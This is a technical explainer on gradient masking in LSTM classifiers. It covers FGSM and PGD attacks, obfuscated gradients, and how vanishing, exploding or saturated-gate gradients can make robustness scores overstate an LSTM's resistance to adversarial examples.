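# Gradient masking in recurrent networks: why LSTMs can look robust to gradient attacks, and how to test whether they are

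## Gradient attacks, LSTMs and what a robustness score shows

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary, its state, from each step to the next. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which engineers use on speech, handwriting, text and network traffic. Like other neural networks, an LSTM can give a wrong output after a tiny, deliberately chosen change to its input. Researchers estimate how well a model resists such changes by attacking it, usually using its gradients, the derivatives that show how to change the input to increase the model's error. If an LSTM keeps its accuracy under a gradient attack, the score doesn't show whether the model is hard to fool or whether harmful changes exist that the gradients don't help find. Researchers call the second case gradient masking.

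### Adversarial examples, budgets and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. "Slightly" needs a number. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for people who test defences, count a changed input $x'$ as adversarial for a natural input $x$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and

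$$D(x, x') \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

The usual distances are the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the L2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole change. The choice matters a lot for sequences, so a budget can't be interpreted without knowing its norm. For example, a recording of 100 time steps with 10 measurements each contains 1,000 numbers. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every number by 0.1, which gives a total change with an L2 length of about 3.2. An L2 budget of 0.1 only allows a change of 0.1 to one number, or of about 0.003 to all of them.

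An evaluation also needs to specify what the attacker knows. White-box access means that the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, because a model that is robust against white-box attackers is also robust against attackers who know less. That inference holds for the best possible white-box attacker, but a typical evaluation runs one particular gradient attack for forty steps, and a model that withstands it may still be vulnerable to attackers who know less.

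Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, and random trials are nearly useless for finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the correctly classified inputs on which it fails. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input. If the attack fails, the evaluator scores the input as robust, though a better attack might have fooled the model. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly and an attack fools it on 500 of those. The reported robust accuracy is 40%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

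That is why *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its attack results upper bounds on robust accuracy. Combining several attacks tightens the bound, but it is still an upper bound. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst outcome over many attacks for each input, and even that gives only a lower bound on the true worst-case error rate.

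### FGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse; $\theta$ are the model's parameters, which stay fixed; and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each number in the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ changes every input number by the most the L∞ budget allows.

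The reasoning behind FGSM comes from linear models. If a unit computes $w^\top x$, a change $\eta$ to the input shifts its output by $w^\top \eta$, and under an L∞ limit of $\varepsilon$ the largest shift comes from $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the output shifts by 5, although each input changes by only 0.05. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, FGSM raised a shallow classifier's error rate on handwritten digits to 99.9%.

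Goodfellow and colleagues name LSTMs among the architectures designed to behave in very linear ways so that they train easily, and they expect attacks that need little computation to damage such models. The results they give alongside this argument are for image classifiers. If the reasoning also holds for LSTMs, it is surprising when an LSTM resists FGSM, and researchers should investigate why.

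For anything but a linear model, FGSM is an extrapolation from a single point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big).$$

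The step size $\alpha$ is usually smaller than $\varepsilon$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For L∞, this means clipping each number to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For L2, it means shrinking the whole change to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer, and an L2 attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. Evaluators often run the attack several times, each from a different random point inside the budget, and these runs are called restarts.

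Trust in PGD rests largely on an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They started it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence, but it comes from image classifiers, and they concede that isolated points of much higher loss could exist. The conjecture also compares gradient attacks only with each other, and misleading gradients may cause all of them to fail.

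Later audits found that gradient attacks often overstated robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack* reports that, on a network trained on handwritten digits to resist attack, its method gave an upper bound more than 22% below the one from PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-attacked more than 50 published models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. A version of AutoAttack that needs slightly more computation found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for every model but one. For 13 models, AutoAttack lowered the figure by more than 10%. So there is reason to doubt a robustness score based on one gradient attack, whatever the network's architecture.

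### How an LSTM computes, and where its input gradients come from

At time step $t$ an LSTM layer receives an input vector $x_t$ and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$. Leaving out some optional extra connections, the equations that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) set out in *LSTM* are, in common notation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
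i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + R_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $R$ and the vectors $b$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The candidate $g_t$ is new content the layer could store, with values between −1 and 1. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the cell state, and the forget gate sets how much of the old cell state stays. The output gate sets how much of the cell state shows in the hidden state, which passes to later layers and the next time step. If a cell entry's forget gate is 1 and its input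 gate is 0, the entry stays the same through the step, whatever the input is. The original LSTM had no forget gate. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) dates the forget gate to 2000 and notes that setting $f_t = 1$ everywhere recovers the original design.

A gradient attack needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each $x_t$. A recurrent network feeds its output back into itself, and the chain rule does not apply directly to a loop, so the attacker unrolls the loop into a chain with one copy of the layer for each time step, all sharing the same weights. Computing gradients backwards along this chain is called backpropagation through time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) showed in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* that attacks built for ordinary networks work on recurrent ones once the network is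 unrolled.

Write $\delta$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to a quantity, and a bar for the sum inside a $\sigma$ or $\tanh$ before the squeezing. Let $\Delta_t$ be whatever gradient reaches $h_t$ from the layers above. Working backwards from the last step, Greff and colleagues' formulas become:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta h_t &= \Delta_t + R_g^\top \delta\bar g_{t+1} + R_i^\top \delta\bar i_{t+1} + R_f^\top \delta\bar f_{t+1} + R_o^\top \delta\bar o_{t+1}\\
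\delta c_t &= \delta h_t \odot o_t \odot \tanh'(c_t) + \delta c_{t+1} \odot f_{t+1}\\
\delta\bar o_t &= \delta h_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \odot \sigma'(\bar o_t)\\
\delta\bar f_t &= \delta c_t \odot c_{t-1} \odot \sigma'(\bar f_t)\\
\delta\bar i_t &= \delta c_t \odot g_t \odot \sigma'(\bar i_t)\\
\delta\bar g_t &= \delta c_t \odot i_t \odot \tanh'(\bar g_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines collect everything that a change at step $t$ does to the loss, both directly and through step $t+1$. The other four divide that effect among the gates and the candidate. The input touches the layer only through those four sums, so its gradient is

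$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = W_g^\top \delta\bar g_t + W_i^\top \delta\bar i_t + W_f^\top \delta\bar f_t + W_o^\top \delta\bar o_t .$$

The result is one vector per time step. FGSM takes the signs of all of them together and moves the entire sequence at once.

Ordinary training never uses this last formula for the bottom layer. It needs gradients for the weights, and Greff and colleagues note that gradients for the inputs are needed only when there is a layer below to train. An LSTM can therefore train well without anyone having checked its input gradients, which the attacker depends on. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2017) reports that an LSTM-based speech model had gradients close to zero for the first 60,000 points of the audio.

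Gradient attacks do work on some LSTMs. Papernot and colleagues attacked one that classified film reviews as positive or negative, using derivatives from the unrolled network to choose replacement words. Changing about 9 words in reviews averaging 71 words made the model misclassify all 2,000 reviews, so its gradients were clearly useful to the attack. However, the test favoured the attack, because the reviews came from the model's training data and replacing a word is not a small change. The model also averaged its hidden states over all time steps before classifying, which gives each word a short route to the output.

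### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

The term gradient masking comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which uses it for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored example and so has no gradient to follow. The model is still sensitive to small input changes in some directions, and an attacker can find those directions by other means. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that masking may make gradient attacks fail without reducing the set of harmful changes.

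*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes the difference geometrically. Making a model robust moves the boundary between classes further from the data point, while masking leaves the boundary in place and changes the gradient so that it points elsewhere. Some of the paper's measurements on image classifiers show how much the two can differ. All attacks in the table have an L∞ budget of 8/255. SPSA estimates a direction from the model's outputs alone.

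| Network | Accuracy with no attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples (ε = 8/255) | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Trained on FGSM examples (ε = 16/255) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained normally, with clipped weight gradients | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |

The network trained on FGSM examples is more accurate under FGSM than with no attack, but its accuracy falls to zero under PGD. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how a network can come to mask its gradients without being designed to. Training against a one-step attack has at least two very different optimal solutions. The network can become one with no high-loss inputs nearby, or one where such inputs exist but the one-step attack is bad at finding them. The clipped network in the bottom row is a less extreme case, and Gomes argues from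 results like these that masking is a matter of degree.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose construction necessarily causes gradient masking, not for networks that learn to mask gradients during training. It distinguishes three types of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because an operation has no usable derivative or the arithmetic breaks down. Thermometer encoding, a defence for images, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. This row changes in jumps as the pixel value changes, and its derivative is zero between jumps. Rounding has the same effect in networks that store numbers at low precision to save memory, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes. Arithmetic alone can also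 shatter gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in ballot-mark classifiers that often gave answers with 100% confidence, and traced these zeros to the limits of floating-point numbers.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of units on each run, so the gradient from one run is for a different network than the next run uses. Athalye and colleagues got a usable direction by averaging gradients over ten runs.

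Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, typically when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. The standard example is PixelDefend, which rebuilds an image with a generative model before classifying it. An LSTM unrolled over a long sequence is also a very deep computation, so this is the type it most resembles. But its recurrence is meant for processing sequences, not for defence, so the broader term "gradient masking" fits it better.

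Athalye and colleagues applied this scheme to nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers designed new attacks around the way each of the seven obscured its gradients, and broke six completely and one partly. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, the one partly broken, kept 55%. The other two defences trained on adversarial examples, and the researchers could not reduce their accuracy below what the original papers had claimed.

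None of those defences was a recurrent classifier, so the study is not direct evidence about LSTMs. But it shows that competent teams can run iterative gradient attacks, report the results honestly and still be wrong by tens of percentage points. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the testing literature, lists newer cases of the same problem and finds no single procedure that handles masking in every setting.

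### The hypothesis, and what would count for or against it

Some robustness scores for LSTMs may reflect unhelpful gradients rather than an absence of adversarial examples. Researchers still use gradient attacks to produce such scores. Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) tested LSTMs and a related recurrent design for detecting network intrusions, first with FGSM and then with further FGSM and PGD runs. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran the same two attacks and ranked their LSTM between a convolutional network, which was robust, and a random forest, whose performance collapsed. They offer a rival explanation, that LSTMs and convolutional networks have smooth decision surfaces that take a larger change to cross. If they are right, the LSTM should resist any attacker with the same perturbation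 budget. If the gradients are masked, an attacker who finds a direction without relying on them should do markedly better.

An adversarial example within the same budget, on an input where the gradient attack failed, supports the gradient masking hypothesis. One such example shows that the model is not robust on that input. It does not prove that the gradients were at fault, because PGD can also fail when its step size is badly chosen, as Croce and Hein show. The evidence is much stronger if the successful attack never used the target's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* gives an example with a network trained to withstand small changes. FGSM fooled the network on 10% of inputs when applied directly, and on 39% when the examples were made on a separate substitute model.

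The same experiment also gave evidence against gradient masking. When training used a larger budget, the direct attack succeeded on 0.9% of inputs and the substitute's examples on 1.3%. When the attacker's budget then rose by a third, the direct attack reached 30% and the substitute's examples only 10%, so the network's own gradients were more useful to the attacker than the substitute's. *Fluently Lying* (2026) similarly argues that its results for an object detector do not fit obfuscated gradients, because white-box attacks had a large effect while examples from other models had none.

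Evidence against gradient masking is always weaker than evidence for it, because an untried attack may succeed where others failed. Only a certified bound, a proof that no change within the budget alters the output, settles the question for a given input. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on a range of models, finds SPSA weaker on all but one type, and concludes that the others have no gradient masking. Gomes's clipped network shows that this test can miss masking. The network passes, since SPSA left it 41% accuracy and PGD left it 11.5%, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

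## How an LSTM can mislead a gradient attack

A gradient attack can fail because the input gradients are too small or point in the wrong direction. In a long sequence, the gradient at early time steps can be so small that the attack leaves those steps almost unchanged. Saturated gates, which are so close to 0 or 1 that small input changes hardly move them, can make the gradient point away from the most harmful change.

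### The input gradient in a plain recurrent network

Many sequence classifiers give one answer, after the last step. The simplest recurrent layer of this kind has the state

$$s_t = \tanh(a_t), \qquad a_t = U x_t + W s_{t-1} + b,$$

and a loss $L$ that depends only on the last state, $s_n$. A change to the input at step $k$ alters $s_k$, which alters $s_{k+1}$, and so on to the end. The chain rule multiplies these effects together:

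$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = U^\top D_k \,\big(W^\top D_{k+1}\big)\cdots\big(W^\top D_n\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_n}, \qquad D_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh'(a_t)\big).$$

The diagonal matrix $D_t$ holds the slopes of tanh, which lie between 0 and 1. Each step after $k$ adds one factor $W^\top D_t$ to the gradient, so the gradient for an input 100 steps before the end contains 100 of these factors.

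Gong and Poellabauer found near-zero input gradients in their speech model and argue from this product that the gradient must vanish in any long sequence. They bound each factor by 1 because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, but this leaves out $W$, which can be large. Even if every factor were at most 1, the product needn't shrink to zero.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) gives a condition on $W$ under which the gradient must vanish. The size of each factor is at most $\|W\|\,\gamma$, where $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector and $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function. If $\eta = \|W\|\,\gamma$ is below 1, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^{\,n-k}$. For tanh, $\gamma = 1$, so the gradient must vanish if $\|W\| < 1$. For the sigmoid $\sigma$, $\gamma = 1/4$, so it must vanish if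 $\|W\| < 4$. Above these thresholds, the gradient may vanish, explode or do neither.

The text of Pascanu and colleagues states the condition with the largest eigenvalue of $W$, but their proof needs $\|W\|$, which is the largest singular value. *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016) and *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) both use the singular value. The difference isn't pedantic. Take

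$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $W$ are zero and $W^2 = 0$, so in a linear network with these weights, a state has no effect two steps later. But if the inputs hold the slopes at 1 and 0.1, $DW$ has an eigenvalue of 1.8 and the gradient grows by 80% per step.

Whether gradients grow or shrink depends on the network's state as well as its weights. A single tanh unit with $W = 1.5$ and no bias multiplies the gradient by about 1.5 per step while its state is near 0. Without further input, the state drifts to 0.859 or −0.859, where the slope of tanh is 0.26 and each step multiplies the gradient by 0.39. The same network can therefore have exploding gradients on one input and vanishing gradients on another.

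### The LSTM's cell path and its other paths

An LSTM has a more direct route through time. In the notation of the LSTM equations given earlier, following only the link from each cell state to the next gives

$$\delta c_k^{\text{direct}} = \delta c_n \odot f_n \odot f_{n-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{k+1}.$$

The input at step $k$ changes $c_k$ through the candidate, the input gate and the forget gate. Replacing $\delta c_k$ with $\delta c_k^{\text{direct}}$ in the earlier formulas for those three gives the direct route's share of the input gradient. The product over time contains no weight matrix, so only the forget gates determine how fast this part of the gradient decays. It can't explode, because the forget gates never exceed 1.

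Small differences between gate values have large effects over a long sequence. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2019) describes a constant forget gate $f$ by its timescale, $1/(1-f)$, which is roughly the number of steps a stored value takes to shrink to 37% of its size. The last column below shows when the product becomes too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format in deep learning.

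| Forget gate | Timescale | Product over 100 steps | Steps until the product rounds to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | about 150 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | about 980 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | about 10,300 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, a gradient multiplied by a forget gate of 0.5 at each step rounds to zero after about 25 steps. Gu and colleagues note that standard initial weights put forget gates around 0.5, so this value is realistic at least at the start of training. A common trick raises the gates to about 0.73, which still gives a timescale of only 3.7 steps.

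The cell path is only part of the gradient, because the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ also feeds the gates and the candidate at step $t$. Its effect on the next cell state is

$$\Psi_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1}\odot\sigma'(\bar f_t)\big)R_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(g_t\odot\sigma'(\bar i_t)\big)R_i + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_t\odot\tanh'(\bar g_t)\big)R_g .$$

Since $h_{t-1} = o_{t-1}\odot\tanh(c_{t-1})$, one step from cell to cell has the derivative

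$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = \mathrm{diag}(f_t) + \Psi_t\,\mathrm{diag}\big(o_{t-1}\odot\tanh'(c_{t-1})\big).$$

$h_{t-1}$ also affects $h_t$ by a route through the output gate $o_t$, without changing the cell state. The full gradient sums the contributions of all routes from step $k$ to the last step, and each contribution includes a recurrent matrix $R$ as a factor for every hidden state its route passes through.

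Those matrices can make the gradient through the hidden-state routes much larger than the gradient along the cell path. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) show in *h-detach* that the cell-path terms stay bounded over a fixed number of steps, while the other terms grow with powers of the weights. They also trained LSTMs while randomly blocking gradients through one or the other. On a task that requires remembering symbols for 300 steps, ordinary training reached at most about 82% accuracy, while training with some hidden-state gradients blocked reached 100%. When they blocked cell-state gradients instead, no run passed 60% on classifying handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, where ordinary training reaches 98.5%.

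Those gradients were for the weights, but the input gradient contains the same products over time. So in an LSTM with large weights, the part of the gradient that carries long-range information may be much smaller than the other terms it is added to. An attacker who takes the sign of the sum would then mostly follow those other terms.

Stacking layers shrinks the gradient further, because it must pass through every layer to reach the input. *Gating Revisited* (Turkoglu, D'Aronco and colleagues, 2019) analysed an LSTM with zero states, zero biases and weight matrices that preserve length. Passing down one layer multiplied the gradient by 0.25. Adding the gradient from the next time step raised the factor to between 0.35 and 0.5. In the paper's simulations, LSTM gradients survived fairly well across time steps but vanished quickly across layers. The calculation describes a network near initialisation,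 and trained weights may behave differently. Still, a deep LSTM may have weak input gradients even for short sequences.

### Forgetting and masking

A vanishing input gradient is often not a sign of masking, because the forget gates that shrink the gradient in the backward pass also shrink the stored value in the forward pass. With forget gates fixed at 0.9, a value stored at the first of 100 steps has almost disappeared by the end. The tiny gradient is then accurate, because small changes to that early input barely affect the output.

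There is good evidence that most LSTM units forget quickly, at least in language models. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) measured this without gradients, by comparing a network's activations on the same words after different earlier text. About 70% of the 635 units it mapped lost the effect of the earlier text within three words, while about 13% kept it for more than seven. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) estimated timescales from the forget gates of another trained model, and more than 90% of them were under 10 steps. The few slow units still matter because an attacker may need only those.

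A small gradient counts as masking only if some change within the budget has a much larger effect than the gradient predicts. Suppose the tanh unit with $W = 1.5$ receives a first input of 0.1 followed by 30 zeros, and the predicted class is the sign of the final state. The state settles at 0.859. Lowering the first input by 0.15 makes the state start negative and settle at −0.859, which changes the predicted class. The derivative of the final state with respect to that input is about 10⁻⁹, so the gradient predicts almost no change.

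According to Pascanu and colleagues, a recurrent network without input tends to settle into one of several attractors, which are states that pull in every nearby state. Gradients vanish when the network is close to settling, because small changes to its earlier state lead to the same attractor. But a change that crosses the boundary between two attractors' regions makes the network settle into a different one. The derivative describes only the effect of arbitrarily small changes, so it does not show whether there is a boundary farther away but still within the attack's budget.

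Something similar can happen on an LSTM's cell path if the attacker changes the forget gates. Suppose a cell's forget gate is 0.9 for 100 steps, and the attacker raises the sum inside the gate by 2.4 at every step. An L∞ budget of 0.1 is enough to do this if each step has 40 measurements and their weights average 0.6 in size. The gate rises to 0.99, and the share of an early value that survives all 100 steps rises from 0.000027 to 0.37. A linear estimate from the gradient gives an increase of only about 0.0006, which is too small by a factor of more than 500.

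Experiments on real networks give less clear results. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs on artificial 100-step sequences that were random noise except for a block of values that revealed the class. They compared the input gradients with the block's known position, using an overlap score from 0 to 1.

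| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | Overlap with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 steps | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Middle 40 steps | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Last 30 steps | 100.0% | 0.019 |

With the early block, the LSTM was barely better than guessing, so its negligible gradient accurately reflected how little it used that block. With the middle block, the overlap score was zero even though the LSTM must have used those steps, since nothing else in the sequence revealed the class.

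Near-zero scores like these could come from masking, but they may only show that the gradients were small everywhere, because the score depends on the gradients' absolute size. Even the last block scored only 0.019. An LSTM that took the maximum of its hidden states over all steps, which gives early inputs a short route to the output, also scored 0.002 or less while classifying almost perfectly. The experiment also didn't check whether any small change to the input could flip the answer.

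Ismail and colleagues also derive the decay mathematically, but their simplified formula multiplies by the output gate at every step. A signal that stays on the cell path passes through the output gate only once, when it leaves, so the formula overstates the decay.

Their test on brain scans comes closer to an attack. Volunteers performed a task and then rested, and the LSTM had to identify the task. The rest period contained no useful information, as models trained on it alone did no better than chance. Yet over 70% of the inputs that the LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing these inputs lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, compared with 6% when the top tenth was chosen by a different network with direct connections to earlier steps. The LSTM's own gradients were therefore a poor guide to what it relied on. Removing inputs is a much larger change than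 an adversarial budget usually allows, so the result only suggests that an LSTM can mislead a gradient attack.

Training also affects the gradients at early steps. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) repeatedly replaced the inputs that had the smallest gradients and trained the model to keep its output the same. This reduced the bias towards late steps, so the architecture doesn't make weak early gradients inevitable.

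### Why L2 attacks suffer more than L∞ attacks

FGSM and L∞ PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 10⁻²⁰ changes its input as much as an entry of 10. In the tanh example, the derivative at the first input is tiny, but its sign is correct. FGSM with a budget of 0.15 therefore lowers every input, including the first, by the full 0.15 and changes the predicted class.

An L2 attack steps along the gradient itself, so it changes the inputs with the largest gradients most. In the same example, the last time step accounts for 84% of the squared length of the change. With an L2 budget of 0.15, the final state drops from 0.859 to about 0.81, and the class stays the same. Repeating the attack step doesn't help, because the gradient at the first input stays negligible. A change of the same size to the first input alone would have changed the class.

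An LSTM with forget gates of 0.9 has the same problem if its gradient runs mainly along the cell path. The last 10 of 100 steps receive about 88% of the perturbation's squared length, and the attack changes the input at the first step only about 0.00003 times as much as at the last. This is a sensible way to distribute the perturbation if the LSTM has forgotten the early steps, but the attack will miss any early change that could push the LSTM into another attractor.

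Sign-based attacks can also fail, because the sign of zero is zero and an input whose gradient has rounded to zero doesn't move. If the tanh example runs for 200 steps, the computed gradient at the first input is exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM doesn't change that input, so the final state stays positive and the attack fails even though an adversarial example exists.

Rounding can also corrupt the sign of a gradient before the gradient reaches zero. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so when a program adds a small long-range term to terms ten million times larger, most or all of the small term is lost. If the large terms then cancel, rounding error may determine the sign of what remains. The loss comes from the difference in size between the terms, since the format stores 10⁻²⁰ with about the same relative precision as 1.

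FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so even a near-zero entry produces a full-sized change. This complicates Gong and Poellabauer's argument that near-zero gradients in their speech model leave FGSM with meaningful changes only at the end of the recording. The attack fails on the early part only if the gradient entries there are exactly zero, have unreliable signs or belong to audio that the model has forgotten.

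### A saturated gate can reverse the direction

Rescaling a tiny gradient can't help if its sign is wrong. A one-dimensional example shows how a gate can cause this. Let the attacker's loss be

$$L(x) = \sigma(40x - 8) - 0.05x,$$

with the original input at $x = 0$ and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The first term is a gate that is almost closed, with a value of 0.0003. The second is a weak effect that doesn't pass through the gate. A weight of 40 looks extreme for one number, but 40 inputs with weights of 1 that all move together have the same effect.

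The slope of a gate with value $v$ is $v(1-v)$, which is 0.25 at the midpoint but only about 0.0003 here. Multiplied by 40, this adds 0.013 to the slope of the loss, and the other term contributes −0.05. The total is about −0.037, so FGSM moves to $x = -0.3$ and raises the loss by 0.015. Moving to $x = +0.3$ would have opened the gate and raised the loss by 0.967, more than 60 times as much.

PGD from the original input fails in the same way, because the slope stays negative all the way to −0.3. It can succeed from a random starting point. The loss is lowest at about $x = 0.033$, and PGD moves right from anywhere above that. A starting point chosen uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3 is above the minimum with probability 0.45, so ten restarts would almost certainly find the attack. Random starts succeed much less often if several gates must open together. If an attack needs ten independent gates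 of this kind, a single start is above the minimum for all of them about 3 times in 10,000.

A saturated gate doesn't always hide an adversarial example. If the weight is 10 instead of 40, the gate can't open within the budget, since its value at $x = 0.3$ is still only 0.007. The best attack is then to move left, which is what FGSM does. A gate hides an adversarial example only if it is nearly flat at the original input and can still open within the budget.

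Gu and colleagues point out that an LSTM's forget gate has to be very close to 1 to carry information over a long delay, and that the gate is saturated there, with a slope close to zero. At a gate value of 0.99, the slope is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its maximum. The attacker still gets a good gradient for the stored content through the cell path, which stays open. But the gradient through the gate itself nearly vanishes, so the attacker learns little from it about what would happen if they made the LSTM forget.

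### Exploding gradients

Large gradients can also mislead an attacker. The forget gates prevent gradients from growing along the cell path, so an LSTM's gradients explode through the hidden-state routes when the recurrent weights are large. This happens in practice. Programmers usually cap the size of gradients during training, and when Kanuparthi and colleagues removed the cap, ordinary LSTM training became extremely unstable. The cap limits each update to the weights but doesn't remove steep slopes from the finished model.

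The tanh unit shows why a huge gradient can't reliably predict the effect of an attack step. With the unit's state at 0, the gradient grows by a factor of 1.5 per time step and reaches about 4 × 10¹⁷ after 100 time steps. But the final state always stays between −1 and 1, so the gradient predicts its change accurately only for extremely small perturbations. An attack step of ordinary size is far too large for that prediction to hold.

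In a larger network, gradients explode along some directions and not others. Pascanu and colleagues note that training steps then follow only the exploding direction, and they suggest that the slope also changes sharply there, like a wall in the loss surface. They studied changes to the weights, but an L2 attack on the inputs may similarly use nearly all its perturbation budget on a few inputs with enormous gradients, even though a broader change would do more damage.

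Sign-based attacks also ignore the size of a growing gradient, until it overflows. A gradient that grows by a factor of 1.5 per step exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 220 steps, and the computer then records it as infinity. Multiplying infinity by a slope that has rounded to zero gives an undefined result, which has no usable sign.

### How often trained gates saturate

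Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, measured the gates of LSTMs trained to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the Linux source code. In the upper two layers of a three-layer network, gates were frequently saturated, meaning below 0.1 or above 0.9, and behaved almost like switches. First-layer gates mostly stayed between those values. The researchers saw this in all their models but couldn't explain it. Some forget gates were above 0.9 nearly all the time, but no output gate stayed consistently open or closed.

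In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) recorded the input and forget gates of a German-to-English translation model on 10,000 sentence pairs. The values were spread fairly evenly, with no concentration near 0 or 1. They measured only the first layer of the decoder, so the result fits the first-layer pattern that Karpathy and colleagues found.

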